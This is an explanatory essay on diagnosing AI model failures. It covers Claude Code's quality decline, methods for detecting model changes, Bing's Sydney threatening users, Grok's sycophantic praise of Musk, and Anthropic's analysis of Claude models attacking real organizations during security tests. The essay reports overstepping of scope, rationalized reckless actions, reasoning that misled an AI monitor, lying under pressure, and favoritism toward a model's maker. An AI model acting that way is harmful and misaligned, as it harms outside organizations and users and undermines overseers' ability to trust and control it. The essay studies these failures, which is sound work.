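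Adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes in the postmortem. If Cherny was right, part of the trouble came from the model's own judgment about when to think, which it presumably learned in training. The product could then have had a training failure as well as the faults Anthropic listed. Five transcripts from one user are very little evidence, but the idea is easy to test because Claude Code has a setting that turns adaptive thinking off. Anthropic or a customer could run the same tasks many times with it on and off and count the invented facts.

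Anthropic had reversed the effort change by April 7 and fixed the deletions on April 10, but it didn't add the length limit until April 16. If the postmortem is complete, people who had installed the fix should have had normal results for about five days in between. One could also check this against logs like Laurenzo's.

Other outside measurements are less useful. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two rates are almost the same, and the tests compare two models, so they can't show whether Claude Code declined in March. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The direction fits the other reports, but the figure combines defects, security issues and completion rates, so it is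 hard to interpret without knowing how his team calculated it.

### Why both diagnoses took weeks

In both years, several causes overlapped and reached different people at different times. One customer in 2025 might see Chinese characters while another saw sloppy reasoning and a third saw nothing wrong. Together, their reports looked like random complaints. Anthropic began investigating the Claude Code complaints in early March 2026 and at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

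The problem was also hard to see in averages. Suppose Claude fails at 20% of tasks on a normal server and 40% on a wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises only to 20.16%. Even in the worst hour of August 2025, it would have been 23.2%. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so a user could see twice as many failures for a whole session. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Far fewer requests went to the wrong server on other companies' platforms, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's.

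Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because, as the company wrote, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that checks only the final answer can pass a model that made mistakes before reaching it. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's seemingly routine change in traffic.

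In 2026, many Anthropic employees weren't using the same version of Claude Code as the public. An experiment on the company's internal servers made the deletion fault hard to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The fault also appeared only after an hour's break, so an automated test that ran without a pause would never trigger it. The fault got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it.

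Anthropic described this as a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open at the time and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. How rare a case is depends on how people use the product, and Anthropic's staff evidently used and tested it differently.

These delays made the dispute with users worse. Nolan writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and several customers said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full, and it had announced the lower effort setting. But Anthropic didn't yet know about the deletion fault when the complaints began, so its early reassurances may have been sincere, though they were wrong. Customer reports, including specific examples that staff could reproduce, eventually led the company to the causes.

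### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Outsiders have tried to settle such arguments since at least 2023, when many people thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared its March and June versions and found large differences on some tasks. Part of the apparent decline in coding came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers ran it exactly as written. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study couldn't reveal a secret change, because the two versions were openly different.

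*Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out the general problem of deciding whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The sets can come from two companies, or from one company at two different times. Kröger and Barkett's test for edited prompts addresses one case of this problem.

Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to do this. They send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers wobble slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over 24 hourly requests and compare each average with the one for the next 24. For n tokens with averages aᵢ before and bᵢ after, the difference is

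S = (1/n) × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|).

They reported a change only when S was both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The researchers watched 189 endpoints, addresses where a company offers a particular model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Most of the changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or a new prompt. It also needs the probabilities, which were available from only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many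 models.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities by looking for prompts on which a model is almost exactly torn between two words. If z₁ and z₂ are the model's scores for the two words and T is the temperature, a setting for how random the choice is, the chance of the first word is

1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)).

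When the scores are equal, this chance is 50% at any temperature. If a tiny change to the model then raises z₁ by 0.01, the chance at T = 1 becomes 50.25%, a difference that would take a very large number of requests to notice. At T = 0.001 it becomes 99.995%, so a prompt that used to give two different words now nearly always gives the same one.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, with up to five such prompts and three requests for each. A prompt that is still evenly balanced will give the same word all three times on a quarter of days, so they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. This match is good evidence that the method detects real changes, though a complete swap is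 the easiest kind to detect.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test for people who buy access through a reseller and worry that it is substituting a cheaper model. They ask five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number from a list, 50 times each. Models have different favorites, so the pattern of answers works like a fingerprint. For each question, a standard test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sources behave alike. The researchers combine the five values with

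C = (1/5) × [tan(π(0.5 − p₁)) + … + tan(π(0.5 − p₅))]

and turn C back into a single p-value, 0.5 − arctan(C)/π. This gives great weight to one very small value. If four questions show nothing unusual, with p = 0.5, and the fifth gives p = 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. A simple average would be 0.4 and would hide the difference.

The researchers tried the test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost less than five cents once they had built a fingerprint of the genuine model.

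But an alarm doesn't show that the reseller has swapped the model, because the test can also reject the right one. Minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt or lowering the limit on answer length, made it reject the genuine Claude up to 31% of the time. Larger changes, such as a new persona, made it reject the genuine GPT-6 Sol every time.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. But it warns that passing the test shows only that the answers matched on the prompts tested. A dishonest reseller could recognize a well-known test and send its prompts to the real model.

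*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution from problems like Claude's, in which the model keeps its name but something about how it runs changes. Outside tests might have caught the routing fault at its worst, when it affected 16% of requests. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 250 requests were enough to estimate the share going to a different model, with a typical error of about six percentage points or less, so 16% should have been detectable if the long-context servers answered differently enough. The original 0.8% would have been too small to detect, because even with 2,500 requests the error could be nearly two points. Sticky routing would make the fault harder to detect at either rate, since all of an auditor's requests might go to the same kind of server.

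Anthropic says the 2026 faults did not affect Claude's API, so a test of the API should have found no decline. That result would still have helped customers in March, because if answers through the API were steady while Claude Code was getting worse, they could have ruled out new weights and looked for the cause in the program around the model.

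## Did the user provoke it? Bing's Sydney and Grok's praise of Musk

A developer that finds no fault in its software can still blame the user. Microsoft partly blamed users in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot insulted and threatened people. Elon Musk blamed them in November 2025, when Grok declared him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Some users in both cases were trying hard to get strange answers, so the diagnosis depends on how the chatbots answered people who weren't.

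### Two hours with Sydney

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on February 7, 2023. The service combined the company's search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The chatbot was code-named Sydney and had instructions not to reveal that name.

In the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked Bing whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, according to Fortune (2023). Bing called itself Sydney, declared that it loved Roose and insisted that he didn't love his wife. In a column that also ran in The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone" to test its limits. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott,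 similarly told the Times that the more a user tries to "tease it down a hallucinatory path", the more Bing loses touch with reality, according to another Fortune (2023) article.

An essay on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, compares this to improvised comedy, where actors accept a partner's premise and build on it. Roose offered the premise of a hidden self, which fit the secret name already in Bing's instructions.

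Late in the chat, Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. Bing gave him sensible advice, then went back to declaring its love, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), an NPR report. The rake question was neutral, but the model was still receiving the earlier conversation. Someone would have to ask about rakes in a new chat to learn how Bing responded to ordinary shoppers.

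### Microsoft's explanation and the shorter chats

Microsoft explained the hostile replies on February 15 in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It had found that Bing could go wrong in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". Microsoft believed that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It said this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

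Either the length of the chat or the user's tone could have caused Bing's hostile replies. Microsoft could have tested the two separately by running short and long chats, each with polite and rude users, and counting the hostile replies in all four groups. If length is to blame, 20 polite questions should sometimes be enough to make the next answer hostile, while a single rude message might be enough if the cause is tone. Microsoft didn't publish a comparison like this.

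The public examples fit its explanation only partly. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, describes a chat in which a user asked for showtimes for the new *Avatar* film. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet, because it had the year wrong. When the user corrected it, Bing suggested that his phone might have a virus, and later told him, "You have not been a good user." By the eighth of the dozen user messages that Willison quotes or describes, Bing was accusing him of wasting its time. Willison includes only highlights, so the accusation may have come later in the full chat. But the user stayed fairly mild, so Bing can't have been copying his tone.

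An Associated Press reporter had a similar experience in one long conversation, in which Bing compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s (NBC DFW, *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*). The length of that conversation fits Microsoft's description, but the AP also found that Bing became defensive after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes.

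In the shortest example, Marvin von Hagen, a student who had earlier got Bing to reveal its instructions, sent one message. He asked what Bing knew about him, what its honest opinion of him was, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Bing searched the web, found his posts about the leak and called him a potential threat. It said its rules were more important and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

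Von Hagen's question was leading, because it asked Bing to choose between its rules and his safety. His posts, which Bing had just retrieved, gave it something to accuse him of. So this was hardly ordinary use, but the length of the chat can't explain Bing's reply.

Bing's reply to von Hagen also counts against Willison's suggestion that long conversations might have pushed Bing's instructions out of the text the model could process. The reply closely repeats several of those instructions, including the line describing them as "confidential and permanent", so the model still had them when it produced the threat.

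In each of these shorter chats, the user challenged Bing itself by disputing its facts, bringing up its mistakes or exposing its rules. Another user got a long lament just by pointing out that Bing couldn't remember earlier chats. Challenges may therefore have mattered more than length, though longer chats give users more chances to make them.

### What Microsoft's limits and ChatGPT's manners reveal

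On February 17, Microsoft limited chats to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* repeats the explanation that long sessions confuse the model. Willison reported the same day that Bing had also begun refusing to talk about itself. Alarming replies seemed to become rarer, but either change could have been responsible. If Microsoft had introduced only the limit, it would have learned whether length was the problem.

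The AP found ChatGPT far less likely than Bing to insult people, usually because it declined to engage or dodged the provocation. Users had been trying to provoke ChatGPT since November 2022, so provocation alone can't explain why Bing behaved differently. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought that Microsoft had removed the filtering that made ChatGPT safer. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. He pointed to a line in the leaked instructions that required answers to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".

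Either theory would make Bing's hostility partly a fault in how Microsoft prepared the model. But the two products differed in their models, instructions, access to search and perhaps their training, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. It does show that users could provoke a chatbot of that period in similar ways without it threatening anyone.

### Why a screenshot gives no rate

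Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" out of about a million tester previews. He may have been right that they were rare, but the public examples can't establish this because they include only the conversations that somebody chose to publish. Many other hostile chats may have gone unpublished.

The million is also the wrong number to divide by if trouble mostly comes in long chats. Microsoft reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, or roughly 25 turns, which is well past its 15-question threshold. In a million chats, that would be 10,000 long ones. If 200 of those turned hostile, Mehdi could truthfully call the problem rare because the overall rate would be 0.02%, but the rate among long chats would be 2%.

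Screenshots can also make a rare reply look common. A reply that occurs once in a million answers still appears 1,000 times in a billion, enough to fill a week of news coverage. People share the strangest replies and others copy the prompts that produced them, so the number of examples can grow quickly even if the model hasn't changed.

To estimate how common a bad reply is, an investigator has to add up its rate across different kinds of request:

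overall rate = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ.

Here qᵢ is the share of requests of kind i, and pᵢ is the chance that such a request gets the bad reply. A famous screenshot shows only that pᵢ is above zero for one kind of request.

Suppose one request to Grok in 10,000 is bait, and bait produces absurd praise of Musk 90% of the time. Suppose also that one request in 200 is a plain comparison between Musk and someone else, and 20% of these produce absurd praise. A million requests would then yield 90 absurd replies to bait and 1,000 to plain comparisons. Nearly all the famous screenshots might still show replies to bait, because those are funnier.

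### Grok ranks Musk first

xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025. By that Wednesday, X users were sharing replies in which @grok praised Musk at the expense of almost anyone they named. Musk responded that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting", as Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports. He had similarly blamed users in July, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

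Adversarial prompting means wording a request to get a model to break its usual rules. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* and Engadget describe requests ranging from neutral questions to obvious bait.

| Request | How leading it was | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the single greatest person in modern history | Doesn't mention Musk | Musk |
| Who is fitter, Musk or LeBron James? | Names Musk but doesn't favor him | Musk, for "holistic fitness" |
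| Who would win a fight, Musk or Mike Tyson? | Names Musk but doesn't favor him | Tyson is stronger, but Musk might win with gadgets |
| Did population decline cause the fall of Rome? | Attributes the theory to Musk or to Bill Gates | Yes if it was Musk's theory, no if it was Gates's |
| Who would be best at drinking urine? | Meant to embarrass | Musk |

Only the last of these looks adversarial. The first is the best evidence against Musk's explanation, because the user asked for one name and didn't suggest any. But it is only one reply, and asking for one name can make a slight preference look strong.

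The fitness question came up in a thread about a picture of Musk's physique beside the singer Billie Eilish's, according to BroBible's *Grok Makes Ridiculous Claim That Elon Musk Is Fitter Than LeBron James*. Someone had already asked Grok to compare those two when another user brought up James. Grok first told that user that James was the better athlete but still gave Musk the edge, and the user then pressed it for a clear choice. *Asking Grok* found that most requests to @grok are replies within threads, so even a neutral question may come with plenty of text that suggests an answer.

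eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites a Rolling Stone report that users were baiting Grok with increasingly absurd requests, but according to PC Gamer, they started after seeing how much Grok was fawning over Musk. The baiting can explain why the praise became so crude, but not why Grok was already fawning. The Daily Beast also points out that many of the requests were open-ended.

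PC Gamer also describes a reply about Musk scoring in a Super Bowl, in which Grok left a placeholder where a supporting fact should have gone. This suggests that Grok's praise came before any evidence for it, though one garbled reply doesn't prove much.

### What Grok's instructions said

In *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, The Verge checked xAI's published prompts and found that the company had edited them three days earlier. The new text banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its answers on beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or earlier Grok posts. The Verge found nothing in the prompts that clearly explained the praise.

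If those instructions applied to @grok, its answer about Rome probably broke them, since the two versions differed only in who held the belief. The published text didn't cover praise of Musk's fitness, because @grok could praise his stamina without adopting any of his opinions.

But when The Verge asked the private version of Grok to compare Musk and James, it replied that James had a much better physique. That is only one answer, and the question may have been worded differently. Still, The Verge had the impression that the praise appeared only on X, which would suggest a cause specific to the public bot, such as an extra instruction, a different model or the posts it was reading. xAI's published prompts had been incomplete in July, so they don't rule out a hidden instruction in November.

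The cause could also be new weights. xAI's own tests found Grok 4.1 considerably more sycophantic than the previous model. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It’s Very Eager to Please* reports scores of 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without, up from 0.07. These tests measure how far Grok goes along with users, not favoritism toward Musk. A more agreeable model might give more extravagant replies to people who plainly wanted a funny answer, but nobody in the Rome example asked Grok to treat Musk better than Gates.

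The most likely diagnosis is that @grok already leaned toward Musk that week and users then exploited the lean. It is still unknown whether the lean came from its training or from something xAI had added to the public bot. The company deleted many of the replies and didn't answer Engadget's questions about why, which left outsiders with fewer complete threads to study.

### Separating provocation from disposition

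An investigator can learn much more by rerunning a conversation than by reading it. In an earlier example, Dana spent twenty messages telling a chatbot to play her most devoted fan, then shared a screenshot of its praise for her pastry plan. The table shows invented rerun results for two chatbots that both gave the praise in that screenshot.

| Test, repeated many times | Share of flattering replies: chatbot A | Chatbot B |
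|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 90% | 90% |
| Full conversation with the fan instructions replaced by neutral ones | 2% | 60% |
| Dana's last question alone | 2% | 55% |
| Full conversation given to other companies' models | 85% | 15% |

Chatbot A flatters Dana because she told it to, and most of its competitors do the same. Chatbot B flatters people without being told to. It also gives way to pressure unusually easily, since other models mostly resist Dana's instructions.

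The full conversation has to include everything the model received, not just what the user typed. Von Hagen's message would be a poor test without the web pages Bing found, because they may have prompted the threat. The test also needs repeating, because a single result may be due to chance. If 3,000 runs never produce the reply, its rate for that input is probably below about 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million runs without the reply.

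Replacing leading wording in a prompt shows how much it affected the answer. A user on X tried a simple version of this with the Rome question, attributing the same theory first to Musk and then to Gates. With only one reply to each version, the result could easily be luck. If Grok ignored the name and agreed half the time, it would agree with Musk and disagree with Gates in a quarter of such tests. With 20 replies to each version, agreeing with Musk 18 times and Gates 4 times would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

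Shortening a conversation removes content as well as length. An investigator who cuts Roose's chat down to the rake question also removes the questions about the shadow self. A better test would keep the same number of turns but replace the personal ones with questions about gardening. If Bing still declared its love, the length of the chat was the cause, and if it answered normally, the cause was the personal content.

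Outsiders can no longer try this on the original Sydney, because Microsoft ended the last public access to that model in August 2024. In 2023 Microsoft had the conversations and the model, so it could have run every test in the table.

### Measuring the effect of a leading question

More recent studies apply the name-swap test on a much larger scale. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, in prompts that mentioned an investment in the model's own developer, an investment in another company, or no investment. Each question came in plain, formal and casual wording. Every model gave 3,000 answers about its own developer, 15,000 about other companies and 3,000 with no investment mentioned. Claude models rated a crash less likely when the investment was in Anthropic, and also favored their developer in a second test about a tweet. GPT models were neutral, and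 Gemini models leaned slightly against Google.

The models showed this bias without provocation, when answering a question that a cautious investor might ask. The researchers worded the question three ways, so one unlucky phrase can't explain it.

Grok did badly on a related test. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models treat their own developer's controversies with how they treat those of other companies. A score of zero means no partiality. Grok 4.20 had the highest score of any model, at 0.183 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.205). Two other Grok models scored 0.130, compared with 0.037 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.031 for GPT-5.5. These Grok models are newer than the one that praised Musk, and playing down a scandal is different from calling him the greatest person alive. But the result makes it more believable that Grok favors its maker without being provoked by users.

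Other tests measure how far a model gives way under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that give a model a reason to lie. The test compares each answer with what the model says without that pressure, so mistakes don't count as lies. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. According to The Decoder, Grok 4.1 lied 49% of the time with reasoning and 46% without, although xAI had trained it to be more honest.

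The developer's instructions also affect how readily a model goes along with a user. In Naveed and Fain's study, the same model resisted a user's wrong answer far more often when its instructions prioritized accuracy than when they called for flattery.

### Pressure that a developer should expect

Microsoft had a reasonable defense for some of what Bing did. Mehdi told NPR that the company hadn't expected people to have hours-long personal conversations with a search engine, and that laboratory testing can find only so much. A reply that takes two hours of probing to produce is poor evidence of how the chatbot responds to someone looking up film times. If developers had to prevent every output that a determined person could extract, their chatbots would have to refuse much harmless fiction and role-play.

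But Microsoft had good reason to expect some provocation. In 2016, users had taught its chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist remarks. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a test version of Sydney had called them "desperate or delusional". The company also wanted testers to push the new Bing, and thanked them for "really testing the capabilities and limits of the service".

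Under its leaked instructions, Bing was supposed to do something similar but harmless if a user created a situation to get harmful content, including by "testing" or "acting". When it threatened people instead, it departed from its written guidance, even if the user had provoked it. Its declaration of love to a columnist is harder to classify because the instructions didn't clearly cover it.

The effort a user needed is better evidence of provocation than the user's intent. Roose set out to test Bing's limits and spent two hours doing it. The user who wanted to see *Avatar* merely insisted, correctly, that it was 2023. People contradict chatbots all the time, so a model that turns hostile when corrected will do so in ordinary use. A public chatbot that can't fairly compare its owner with an athlete will also show that fault in ordinary use. Grok answers questions on Musk's own social network,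 where people argue about him constantly, and xAI had since July been writing instructions to keep his opinions out of its answers.

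## Claude's harmful actions in tests: two diagnoses that Anthropic revised

In 2026, Claude models attacked real organizations during security tests, without anyone provoking them. They were working alone, for 10 to 34 hours at a time, on exercises that Anthropic had set. Anthropic first blamed mainly the test setup, then concluded within six weeks that the models' own tendencies were also at fault. The models were running without their usual safeguards, so these were not failures of a public product. Anthropic published much more of its search for causes than developers usually do.

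### The first explanation

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. Anthropic runs such tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it could be. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for anything similar. In six of them, Claude had reached the open internet and gotten into the systems of three organizations.

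Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, so it had some reason to treat the real systems it came across as part of the exercise, especially since practice networks often include realistic details. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models involved had stopped once it realized its target was real.

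A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two provisional findings about the models themselves. Anthropic published the full analysis on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It describes biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which they pursued the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic regretted making strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

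By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did, and found no other case as serious.

### Causes that overlapped

Four things had gone wrong at once:

- A configuration error left the internet connection open, which is a harness fault.
- The prompt stated that there was no internet access, which was false.
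- The prompt didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, which is a gap in the written guidance for the task.
- The models continued despite signs that they were affecting outsiders, which suggests a training failure.

Anthropic believes that closing the connection would have prevented all the incidents. This makes the open connection a cause, but the connection doesn't explain why a model that found itself on the internet then attacked someone.

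The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still blamed the test environment, which it said "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". Anthropic held roughly that position in July, but by September it doubted that every model had sincerely believed the environment.

The tests also had faults of their own, and the models described their targets in different ways.

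| Model | What it took the real systems to be | Further fault in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | The command for giving up didn't work |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was taking part | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet | The practice target shut down after 24 hours |
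| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | None reported |

The faulty setup explains more of the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 than of the others. The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer finish the task, and tried to give up eight times. Anthropic finds this incident less worrying than the others, although the model hardly ever considered that it might be attacking an unrelated organization.

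### What Mythos 5 could recognize

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. The model published harmful software, which 15 outside systems ran, and then it got into a security company's database. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then decided that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones by showing other copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the other 27%.

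Differences in setup may explain some of this gap. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while nobody had asked during the incident. The copies also hadn't read the false statement about internet access, so they had less reason to expect a simulation.

A model that trusts such a statement should need strong evidence to abandon it, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each output is three times as likely to come from a real network as from a simulated one. After n independent outputs, the odds that the network is real are

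(1/99) × 3ⁿ.

After five outputs, the odds are about 2.5 to 1, so the model should assign a 71% probability to the network being real. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, but the outputs weren't independent, because a very good simulation would make all of them look real. Someone who suspects a simulation should look for a test that it would fail. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the network was real.

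Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. By action 250, the share had fallen to about 15%, though the model had seen more evidence by then. The harness twice condensed the transcript to save space. The share fell to nearly zero after the first time but rose to about 40% after the second, which suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the transcript presented the model's history.

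Acknowledgments also rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

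The model contradicted itself, so some of its answers about what it believed must have been wrong. But this is also a weakness of questioning the model, because Anthropic can't be sure which wording, if any, got a true answer.

### Editing the evidence

In resampling, Anthropic took the transcript up to a chosen point, edited one thing, and ran the model many times from there. If the model then acts differently, the edited material must affect its behavior. This method doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself.

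In one experiment, Anthropic added signs that the network was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which the model noted that the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the practice network in about 45% of runs, about as often as without the added signs. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, because if a false belief had permitted the attacks, weakening it should have made them less common.

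A single line stating that a system was live on the public internet and not a replica had a much larger effect. It stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it did matter to Mythos 5 whether its targets were real, but it seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop. That is too much evidence to require when a mistake could do serious harm, and Grok's assumption of good intent has the same problem. However, the line was an odd thing for a network tool to print, so the model may have taken it as a hint from the people running the test.

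Anthropic separately inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" because a few turns of the model's own activity could outweigh the instruction. The same pattern appeared in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

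In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope in the original prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reminder experiment makes this less certain. A rule in the prompt would have come before the model built up momentum, but it would have been dozens of turns old when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and more than 1,800 actions old when Opus 4.7 found the real company.

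Anthropic later built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, so stating the scope is not always enough to prevent such actions. The rate is probably higher than in an ordinary test, because the AI that ran the exercises was trying to draw out bad behavior. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 also described the situation, this time correctly, as at least partly fake.

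Resampling has limits. An edit may look unnatural, and in longer reruns another Claude model has to make up the outputs that follow. The model also starts partway through a transcript full of its earlier decisions, so it may continue the pattern. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between edited versions than in any single percentage.

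### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic examined 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. For 44 of them, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts that it didn't write down, but the tool's descriptions can be made up, and Anthropic considers this only weak evidence.

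In a second analysis, the tool found signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers where the model had called its actions harmless. Some of the tool's descriptions included phrases like "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

Despite its mistake in July, Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For Mythos 5, resampling seems more informative, since what the model wrote didn't match what it did. Its reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to detect sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

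### Different causes in two other models

Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic edited the transcript to find out which mattered more, whether the target was real or whether the model had permission.

| Edit | Runs that acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
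| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the runs in the 23% only read pages or data, so the missing statement of scope explains more of this incident than the false statement about the internet does.

The model's training was also partly to blame, because Opus 4.7 raised the question of whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack and whether that authorization covered a real company, the model said every time that it had no permission. But those were leading questions, and a model that tends to agree with its questioner might say so regardless.

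In July, the internal research model had looked like the good example. After its practice target shut down, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. The model stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

When Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behavior may have been luck. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. But its decisions may not be independent, in which case a model that continues once could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

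The model behaved much better when Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. The lack of a working exit was a cause of the attack, as with the early Opus 4.6.

### The search through training

OpenAI had found good evidence about ChatGPT's goblins by watching them become more common during training. Anthropic looked for a similar rise in biased reasoning. It used AI classifiers to find training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it.

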